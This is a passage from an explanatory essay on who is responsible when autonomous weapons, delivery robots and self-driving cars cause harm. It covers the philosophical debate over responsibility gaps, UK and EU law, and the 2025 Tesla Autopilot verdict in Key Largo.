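The US Department of Defense has relied mainly on advance control. Its Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement is a weaker requirement than control, and the directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack, although the Patriot shootings show that such weapons also need careful review.

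The drone could satisfy these rules if officials judged six hours and 400 square kilometres appropriate. The word "appropriate" lets them require more human involvement near a city than over open sea, which is sensible. The word also leaves that judgment to the department that wants to use the weapon.

International talks have not produced a binding rule. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus. The group's last scheduled session was from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It can only make proposals, and the convention's members will consider next steps at a review conference in November. In its 2025 draft, the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on the types of target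 and on how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates. The officers set the same limits for the drone, so an agreement along these lines would require advance control without settling whether it is enough.

### A supplier's limits

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which supplied models to the US military, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Department of Defense insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic did not agree, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

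Anthropic was claiming a kind of control over deployment that Ekelhof's six phases don't include. A supplier may know its product's weaknesses better than any commander, which is a good reason to listen to it. But a contract doesn't let it see or stop a particular strike, and the department can look for a less demanding supplier. The department could also object that elected governments should decide how a country fights, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. That objection is strong when the dispute is about which uses of force are right, but weaker when it is about whether the software works, because electing a government doesn't affect a weapon's reliability.

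## How responsibility should be divided when control is shared

Commanders, planners, designers and ministers already share control over a weapon, and a supplier that limits how armed forces use its software also has some. When a machine controlled by so many people hurts someone, we need a way to decide what each of them is responsible for.

Suppose one of the grocery company's on-call robots finds a skip blocking the pavement at dusk. It sends a request for help, and the remote assistant suggests a way round. The robot has to reverse to take that route, and as it does, it knocks over a man with a walking stick, who breaks his wrist. Investigators find that five people contributed to the accident.

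| Person | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Engineer (designer) | Wrote the reversing software and tested it mostly in daylight; asked for another week to test it at dusk |
| Test manager (designer) | Refused the extra week |
| Head of operations (grocery company) | Extended deliveries past sunset without asking how the robots performed in poor light |
| City official | Approved the longer hours without asking for test results |
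| Remote assistant (grocery company) | Suggested the path, using a screen that showed only the view ahead |

### Many hands and small shares

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in 1980. Sometimes the difficulty is that outsiders can't find out who did what. Here the investigators know that, but each person did only a little, which is a deeper difficulty. The official left out one question, and the assistant did her job with the screen she had. If none of these lapses deserves much blame, nobody seems to deserve much blame for the broken wrist.

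According to the dilution objection to the redistribution view, even if the control that an operator loses passes to other people, it may pass to so many that none of them has enough to deserve blame. For example, if we divide responsibility equally among 100 contributors, each bears 1%. If a share below 5% is too small for blame, we can't blame anyone.

That arithmetic treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so each person's share shrinks when someone else joins in. Money does work this way, so if the man's losses come to £6,000, each contributor pays less when more people contribute. But two people who push a third off a bridge are not each half to blame for the murder, and recruiting more helpers would not reduce anyone's guilt. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people can be responsible for the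 same harm.

Kiener's view answers the worry about numbers, but it doesn't make a small fault larger. The official's omission would be minor even if only one other person had been involved. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe how an organisation can do wrong through many lapses, each too slight to blame anyone for. In such cases we should look for someone whose job was to notice how the lapses would combine. The head of operations could have learned from two telephone calls that nobody had tested the robots at dusk and that her assistants had no rear view. If the company gave nobody that job, its directors made a worse mistake than any in the table.

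### Four kinds of missing responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who speak of "the responsibility gap" are conflating at least four gaps with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame for wrongdoing | Everyone who contributed has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to others | Nobody can tell the injured man why the robot didn't react to him |
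| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The city can't say how safe the robots are, because the designer keeps its tests secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to carry it out | Nobody at either company thinks that dusk is her problem |

Redistribution can help most with active responsibility, because a company can give someone a duty before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways this can fail. A manager at a technology company may believe that she is making people's lives more comfortable and that side effects are not her concern. Soldiers with a new weapon may know their legal duties but lack the training to fulfil them or the strength to resist pressure from superiors. A job description might correct the manager's mistake, but the soldiers need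 training and better superiors.

Redistributing control only partly fills the gap in moral accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to her patient because it came from a system that even its designers don't fully understand. Moving control from the doctor to those designers doesn't give the patient an explanation. In the robot case, the test manager can explain why he refused the extra week, but perhaps nobody can explain why the software failed to recognise a man with a stick.

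Public accountability may get worse when control moves from governments to private companies. Governments often buy their software from companies, which don't answer to voters and may refuse to say how it works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors for US states who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. If a city lets a company decide how robots behave on its pavements, citizens can question the city about the permit but not the company about the software. The city could reduce this gap by requiring the company to publish the test results as a condition of the permit.

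Redistributing control helps close a gap in culpability only if someone who gained control used it badly. The test manager plausibly did. If he had instead allowed three weeks of tests at dusk and they had revealed nothing, he would still have controlled the software's release but would not have deserved blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think gaps in culpability matter because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and because victims are less likely to receive compensation. They add that the wish to blame someone may lead people to look for a scapegoat, probably the assistant in this case.

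### Five ways to divide responsibility

The simplest principle is to divide responsibility in proportion to control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that people who exert more control should carry more responsibility. This protects the remote assistant, who had very little control over what happened behind the robot. But control has no unit of measurement, so we can only roughly rank the five people by how much they had. The principle also leaves out how well they used it. The engineer would rank highest for the reversing software, which she controlled most directly, even though she was the only one who asked for more tests. It would be fairer to use a person's control to set the most responsibility she can have, and her conduct to determine how much of that she deserves.

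Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues, who studied how people and machines share control. A person's authority over a machine should not exceed her ability to control it, and her responsibility should not exceed her authority. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. In our case, the assistant had the authority to suggest a path but no way to see behind the robot, so she can't be responsible for failing to notice the man. The engineer could judge the software but had no authority to delay its release, so the early release wasn't her responsibility.

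This rule limits responsibility without dividing it, so a company could comply by giving nobody enough authority to be responsible for much. The rule therefore works best before an accident, when managers can still give the assistant a rear camera or let the engineer postpone a release. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want companies to log decisions about design and use, so that people can trace a machine's actions to the humans whose decisions led to them.

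The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a more radical proposal in 2016. When many people's actions combine to cause a harm, he would hold everyone in the network fully responsible by default, whatever they intended and whether or not they were at fault. People can escape this only by showing that they weren't really involved. Floridi compares this to training a neural network, where engineers pass an error back through all the layers so that each one adjusts. His proposal avoids the dilution objection because it doesn't divide responsibility into shares. But it would blame the engineer who asked for more tests as much as the manager who refused them, which is unfair. The proposal makes more sense for assigning future duties, because all five people can do something to prevent the next accident.

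We could also hold the organisation responsible as a whole. The argument is that an organisation can make decisions that none of its members support. Suppose three directors of the company that designed the robot vote separately on whether its brakes, cameras and software are safe enough, and the company will release the robot if a majority approves each part. Each director objects to a different part. Every part then passes by two votes to one, and the company releases a robot that all three consider unsafe. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued from cases like this that organisations are agents in their own right.

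Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that organisations are often moral agents, meaning that they can recognise moral reasons and act on them. But they reject a common argument that an organisation must be a moral agent because otherwise there would be nobody to blame. A company that could respond only to its own interests would be exempt from blame, as a young child is, however much we wanted to blame it. Holding organisations responsible reduces the number of parties involved, but it does not settle how to divide responsibility among them. The injured man would face a designer, a grocery company and a city, each of which could point to the other two. An organisation may also close, as the maker of the Moxie robot did, and leave nobody to answer for what it made.

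The remaining principle is that people can take responsibility voluntarily, as van de Poel and Sand's resident did for her neighbourhood's traffic. If the head of operations had taken responsibility for pedestrians' safety, she would have had a reason to ask for tests at dusk. After the accident, she could have visited the man and explained what went wrong, even if the worst decision was the test manager's. Volunteering can greatly strengthen active responsibility and moral accountability. But nobody has to volunteer, and the people most willing may be conscientious juniors with little power, who would then be in Elish's moral crumple zone.

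| Principle | Engineer | Test manager | Head of operations | City official | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to control | Large share | Large share | Large share | Small share | Very small share |
| Ability, authority and responsibility matched | For the tests she ran and what she reported | For refusing the extra week | For the longer hours | For approving without test results | For what her screen showed |
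| Responsibility without fault | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Organisation as a whole | Designer answers | Designer answers | Grocery company answers | City answers | Grocery company answers |
| Taken on voluntarily | None, unless she offers | None, unless he offers | For pedestrians' safety, if she has offered | None, unless she offers | None, unless she offers |

These principles conflict less than they appear to in the table, because they suit different kinds of responsibility. For blame, the best starting point is to match responsibility to ability and authority, which makes the test manager and the head of operations the main candidates. Organisations are better placed than individuals to pay compensation and explain a long chain of decisions. Floridi's proposal suits the duty to prevent a repetition, which can fairly fall on everyone.

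### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that much of this effort is misdirected because responsibility gaps don't exist. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something a machine or an organisation did, but no human can be blamed. Their main argument is that such a case is contradictory. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

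Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument depends heavily on their definition of a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be attributed to people under leading theories and how much we strongly intuit there should be. A gap in this sense is coherent, because we can intuit that there should be more responsibility than any theory supports. To show that no such gaps exist, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to show that these intuitions are mistaken.

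They attribute the mistake to overlooking either that some harms are accidents or that blame can be indirect. A sober, careful driver dazzled by the sun may hit someone without being to blame, however terrible the result. Someone who sabotages another person's car is to blame for the crash, even though she is nowhere near it. So if all five people had taken proper care, the broken wrist would be an accident, but if the test manager had not, he would be indirectly to blame. A company that used robots to escape blame would be to blame for doing so.

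Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Sparrow's comparison of his autonomous bomber to a human, who would face trial for the same act. If the machine can't respond to moral reasons, they say, we should compare it to a young child. Nobody thinks blame is left unassigned when a toddler breaks a vase. The comparison works less well for a harm as serious as the one in Sparrow's example, because when a toddler fires a gun we ask who left it within reach. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would welcome that question, since it is about indirect blame.

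Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real fault is a control gap. An agent has one if its actual control over what it causes falls short of the moral control we should require it to have, or at least imitate. The delivery robot can't understand why it should avoid hurting people, but it ought to behave as if it did, and at dusk it didn't. They measure the shortfall by risk, so a robot has a control gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for that type of agent. They argue that a robot can make fewer mistakes than a human and still be unacceptable, because we may forgive human weaknesses that a machine needn't have.

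Designers, companies and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the duty of moral control and describe four ways to fulfil it.

| Method | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Make the machine a moral agent | Not possible with any existing robot |
| Give people meaningful human control | Show the assistant the view behind the robot |
| Add safety barriers | A rear sensor that stops the robot, and a soft bumper in case it doesn't |
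| Restrict where and how people use it | No deliveries after sunset |

We can use the idea of a control gap to identify a fault before anyone gets hurt, since the robot had a control gap on its first trip at dusk. The idea also separates how automation changes human control, which the reduction and redistribution views address, from whether people have as much control as morality requires. A control gap exists when they have less. A thermostat may reduce a householder's control over her boiler without creating a control gap. A company might keep as much control over its robots as remote drivers once had and still have too little, because the new robots are heavier and faster.

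Even so, the concept doesn't remove the original problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap in a machine will be due to a failure by the people behind it, who are in principle to blame, and that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. But suppose the robot has a dangerous fault that no reasonable test would have found. If the risk was unacceptable, there was a control gap for which nobody is to blame. If the risk was acceptable because nobody is to blame, a robot can be very dangerous and have no control gap. The first answer is more sensible, but it means that an unacceptable risk can lead to a serious injury for which nobody is to blame, which is what worried Matthias.

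The philosophers Simpson and Müller face a similar difficulty. They accept that nobody may be to blame for some failures of an autonomous machine, just as nobody may be to blame when a bridge collapses despite every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. But they object that engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, whereas the dispute over AI is about how to set such standards.

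Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, later proposed replacing the defective concept with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. After the robot's accident, there would be an epistemic gap until the investigators found out who had refused the extra week. The assistant's power to choose a path without seeing behind the robot would be a control misalignment, and it would remain after the investigation ended. The distinction is useful because better records help with the first problem, but only changing people's powers or equipment helps with the second.

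### What the victim may still lack

Even if Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that the broken wrist is either an accident or somebody's indirect fault, the man may still have trouble coming to terms with it. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) explains this difficulty in terms of "reactive attitudes", the philosophical term for responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which depend on what we think of another person's motives. If a cyclist knocks the man over, he may resent her, then forgive her when he learns that she swerved to avoid a child. Adjusting his attitude this way helps him make sense of what happened. A robot has no motives for him to learn about, so this process may fail, causing him a further harm beyond the injury. The article calls this hermeneutic harm and argues that it can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real.

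A defender of redistribution could reply that the man should resent the test manager. That may help if the manager was careless. But the manager never thought about this man, and refusing a request for a week's work bears little resemblance to what the man experienced, lying injured on a pavement. If everyone was careful, he has nobody to resent or forgive. The company can give him a truthful explanation and an apology, and these may be enough for him, but no division of responsibility can guarantee that.

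*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the dispute about gaps to an older disagreement about how reactive attitudes, such as resentment, relate to responsibility. Some philosophers think people are responsible because it is appropriate to resent or praise them, while others think resentment is appropriate only because people are already responsible. A victim's unanswered resentment is some evidence of a gap on the first theory, but on the second it may be understandable yet misplaced. The article concludes that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. This seems right about blame, but the victim's difficulty is still real, and more people will face it as machines without motives become more common.

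### A theorem about shared responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, preprint, April 2026) presents the dilution problem as a mathematical impossibility. It examines whether responsibility for an outcome can be divided among the individual members of a group of humans and AI agents that act together. The paper calls this "single-locus" accountability. The name is misleading because several members may have a share, though each share must belong to one individual. The division must also satisfy four axioms.

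| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members whose actions had a causal effect on the outcome bear responsibility for it |
| Foreseeability | No member's share exceeds her ability to foresee the outcome, measured as its probability given her action and what she knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one member bears more than a trivial share |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

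The conflict arises when humans and machines form a feedback loop. The robot and its assistant form a small one, since the robot's request affects her answer and her answer affects what the robot does. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such a loop can produce outcomes that only its members causally affect. The first axiom then implies that nobody outside the loop can bear any responsibility for them.

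They measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Call the product A, using the lowest value if the loop contains several machines. The more independent the machines are, the less anyone can foresee what the loop will do, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member's foresight can exceed 1 − A. By the foreseeability axiom, no member's share can exceed 1 − A either. In a loop of n members, the shares therefore add up to at most

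n(1 − A)

Completeness requires the total to be 1, which is possible only if

A ≤ 1 − 1/n

Above that threshold, some responsibility is left over. For the robot and its assistant, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If the robot scores 0.9 for independent action and 0.8 for independent beliefs, A is 0.72. Each member can then bear at most 0.28, so together they bear at most 0.56 and nobody bears the remaining 0.44. This conflict does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

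The threshold rises with the size of the smallest loop, from 0.5 for two members to about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. More members therefore make it easier for the shares to add up to 1, although each share may be tiny. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that when there is no loop, full allocation is always possible, however autonomous the machines are. They also argue that audits after the event can't remove the conflict. A display showing the assistant the robot's beliefs could remove it, but only by reducing the robot's autonomy. If the display cut the score for independent beliefs to 0.5, A would fall to 0.45, below the threshold.

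Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. This is weak support, because the program calculated the leftover responsibility from the same formula that defines the threshold, so the two had to match. They acknowledge that the tests check only whether the model is internally consistent. Their worked examples, which include a hospital and a trading firm, use made-up scores, and nobody has measured A for a real fleet of robots.

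The theorem doesn't refute the redistribution view, because it leaves out most of the people who, according to that view, now have control. The engineer, the test manager and the head of operations are outside the loop between the robot and its assistant. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof treats the way the loop works as fixed, so it assumes that nothing these people do can affect the outcome. But the engineer wrote the rules by which the robot responds, and the head of operations sent it out at dusk. If we count these decisions as causes, the first axiom no longer excludes them and the calculation is no longer valid.

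The foreseeability axiom is also too strict for blame. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun has a one-in-six chance of firing. If it fires, she bears at most a sixth of the responsibility under the axiom, and the other five-sixths belong to no one, since nobody else was involved. That is absurd, and the example doesn't involve a machine or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the contributors' foresight adds up to at least 1.

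Their model also allows machines a share of responsibility. If only humans can be responsible, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold, the assistant's 0.28 is the only share in the loop, and some responsibility goes unassigned whenever A is above zero. Because this conflict arises so easily, we should probably reconsider the axioms before concluding that accountability is impossible.

The result gives more support to shared allocation, provided people share responsibility as a group and not in separate portions. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the conflict disappears if we require only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members but leave the method to later work. Otherwise, they say, we must accept less autonomous machines, give up the limits set by individual causation and foresight, or leave some responsibility unassigned. Floridi's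 proposal gives up the limit set by foresight. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would accept leaving some blame unassigned, because they think no one is to blame for a pure accident.

Much of the conflict comes from applying all the axioms to a single quantity called responsibility. Some limit based on foresight is reasonable for blame, but blame for an injury needn't add up to any particular total. Completeness is reasonable for compensation, because somebody has to bear the full £6,000 cost of the man's injury, even if it is the man himself. But a company can pay for a harm it couldn't have foreseen. If we separate blame from compensation, we can require the grocery company or the designer to cover the full cost without claiming that anyone deserves all the blame.

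## How law and courts divide responsibility

Legal systems separate compensation from blame. They also impose duties that apply before anyone gets hurt, such as a duty to keep a machine's software safe. British and EU legislators have set many of these duties in advance, while in the United States a jury often divides responsibility after a crash. In each place, responsibility may go to the people who had control, those who can pay, or those whose fault is easiest to prove.

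### Britain's replacement for the driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* splits a driver's responsibilities between two kinds of company and the person in the vehicle when the government has authorised the vehicle as self-driving. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it and nobody monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car might qualify on motorways but not in towns. A car that depends on an attentive supervisor, as Uber's test car did, can't qualify anywhere.

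Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this standard. This will probably be the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, since few others could correct a fault. If one of its vehicles commits a traffic infraction, the government can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

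Where a vehicle can travel with nobody in charge inside it, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. A company like Waymo, which develops the software and runs the taxis, could hold both roles. If different companies held them and a driverless taxi stalled in floodwater, the self-driving entity would have to explain why the software drove into the water, and the operator would have to explain any delay in its staff's response.

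The Act requires both companies to be competent, of good repute and "of good financial standing". Parliament therefore wanted companies that have control and can also pay. The government may require each company to nominate an individual, who must consent, to be responsible for the information the company gives the authorities. Like the tracing condition, this gives regulators one identifiable person, but she is responsible for the information, not for how the car drives.

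### The person in the driving seat

The UK Parliament calls someone a "user-in-charge" if she is in an authorised vehicle while it drives itself, and she is in a position to take control but isn't doing so. While the system drives, she commits no offence through the way the vehicle is driven. For example, she isn't guilty if the car speeds or jumps a red light while she reads a book.

She still has to be sober and hold a licence, because the immunity doesn't cover her condition or qualifications. She is responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car has stopped if she chooses to leave it. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere the government hasn't approved.

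The car may be able to prompt her to take over, which the Act calls a "transition demand". The government must set requirements that give her enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until that time runs out. Her immunity then ends, whether or not she has taken over. But if she doesn't respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, and she isn't guilty of an offence that results from its failure to do so. She also isn't guilty if she takes over in time but can't undo something the car has already done, provided she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

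These rules would protect her from much of what Elish describes as a moral crumple zone. The safety driver in Tempe got 0.2 seconds' warning, too little for any regulator to accept as time to prepare. The strength of the protection will depend on how long a transition period is required, which Parliament left to later requirements. Takeover times vary so widely that a period long enough for most people could still leave a slower person criminally liable for something she couldn't prevent.

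She may also have trouble proving her case. To claim immunity in a criminal court, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over hadn't run out. The best evidence will usually be the car's records, which the company is likely to hold. The government can require companies to collect such data and share it with public authorities and insurers, so her immunity depends partly on how the government uses that power.

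The Act's sections on self-driving entities, licensed operators and users-in-charge were still not in force in June 2026, so nobody could yet rely on the new immunity. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*, the government aims to implement the Act in 2027.

| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Tampering offences extended to a vehicle's software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
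| Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Restrictions on marketing terms for automated vehicles | In force from 7 January 2027 |
| Self-driving entity, licensed operator, user-in-charge | Planned for 2027 |

The first two dates come from two Digital Policy Alert entries, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The third comes from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

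The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, already in force according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), makes the insurer pay compensation when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out whether the braking software or the maps were at fault before she gets paid.

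### The EU's provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between a "provider", who develops an AI system or puts its name on one, and a "deployer", who uses it professionally. These correspond roughly to the designer and the operator, although someone who uses a robot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. Most of the duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include recruitment software and the AI in many medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws and excludes military systems, so it has limited direct effect on the machines in this dispute.

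When a hospital buys a surgical robot with high-risk AI, the manufacturer, as provider, must assess the risks, test the system, write instructions and monitor its performance after the sale. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the hospital finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and report the risk.

The provider and the hospital share the duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the robot so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

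This is close to the rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority and ability. A hospital couldn't satisfy it by naming a nurse who has no training on the robot and no power to stop an operation. But Bainbridge's problem remains, because even a trained nurse who knows about automation bias may miss a critical movement. The Act requires that she have the means of control, but it is uncertain how often she will be able to use them.

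The provider's duties can also move from the manufacturer to the hospital. If the hospital substantially modifies the robot, it legally becomes the provider and takes on responsibility for the design it now controls, while the manufacturer must still cooperate with it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

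### Product liability after the sale

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for people who are injured. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

Under both directives, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. It also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after the sale, an ability that Matthias thought would leave nobody responsible.

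Suppose the designer of the delivery robots sells a batch to the grocery company in 2027, and an update in 2029 makes the robots worse at recognising people with walking sticks. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the product had no defect when it left the factory. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. The designer would also be liable if it failed to send an update the robots needed to stay safe.

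The definition of "manufacturer's control" is broad, covering a manufacturer that changes the product, authorises or consents to somebody else's changes, or is merely able to supply updates. If the grocery company refuses to install an update, the designer isn't liable for the result. If the grocery company substantially modifies the robots without the designer's involvement, the law treats the grocery company as the manufacturer.

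On this point EU law closely matches the redistribution view, because a manufacturer that keeps the power to change a machine also keeps the liability. But the ability to send an update gives little control when nobody knows that the robots need one. Waymo could update its whole fleet and still took weeks to find out why its cars were passing school buses. The directive partly allows for this, because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove that defence, which can leave a manufacturer liable for a defect that nobody could have found.

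Other rules concern payment and proof more than control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer, who may have had no influence over the design. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

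### The crash in Key Largo

In the US, the most important verdict so far concerns a crash on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a Level 2 system on SAE's scale, could steer and control the speed, but he had to keep watching the road. The facts both sides accepted before trial appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

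Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

| Decision | McGee | Tesla |
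|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pressed the accelerator | Had set a limit of 45 mph, which a driver could override |
| Where to use Autopilot | Switched it on for this road | Told owners to use its steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere |
| Attention | Looked down for his phone | Had designed the warnings for inattentive drivers |
| Braking | Didn't brake before the impact | Its software detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but didn't brake or sound an alert |

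McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and gave only a visual alert.

Tesla had reason to know that the driver was inattentive. In his three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspended Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system recorded this behaviour but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

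### What each side said about control

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had already settled with them and wasn't a defendant. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better, and made the car brake for the Tahoe. Tesla had made all these design decisions long before the crash and could have changed them. In its report on an earlier fatal Tesla crash, in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond to the recommendations.

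In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the car's safety features. It added that no other car "would have stopped when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" It said tests of advanced 2019 models showed that none could have avoided a crash at that speed. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, but with their driver-assistance features off. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's braking.

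McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he had known it was his job to watch for stop signs and drive safely, but had also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom refused to hold before trial that he was solely responsible. According to Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she relied partly on his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

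It is easier to show that McGee could have prevented the crash than that Tesla could have. He only had to look up, whereas the plaintiffs' own experts admitted that keeping Autopilot off that road wouldn't have stopped him from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. One of them, Mary Cummings, did think the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because the software would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day. Tesla was also the only party that could have reduced the same risk for every other owner.

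### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for the 2019 Autopilot crash (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025).

| | Total award | Tesla's part |
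|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million (74%) |

Tesla therefore bore a third of the responsibility but owed nearly three-quarters of the damages. The difference comes from the punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct and don't depend on its percentage of fault. Before the trial, Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, Fortune (2025) reported. Florida law also lets a jury consider a defendant's financial resources when setting punitive damages, so a poorer company with the same design might have faced a smaller award.

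Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a punitive award makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can behave recklessly even if someone else contributed more to a particular crash. Tesla has a better argument based on a Florida appeal court's decision about another fatal crash. Kuntz (2025), who wrote the opinion, held that the family hadn't shown the level of negligence needed to claim punitive damages, and Tesla says the evidence on that question was materially identical in both cases.

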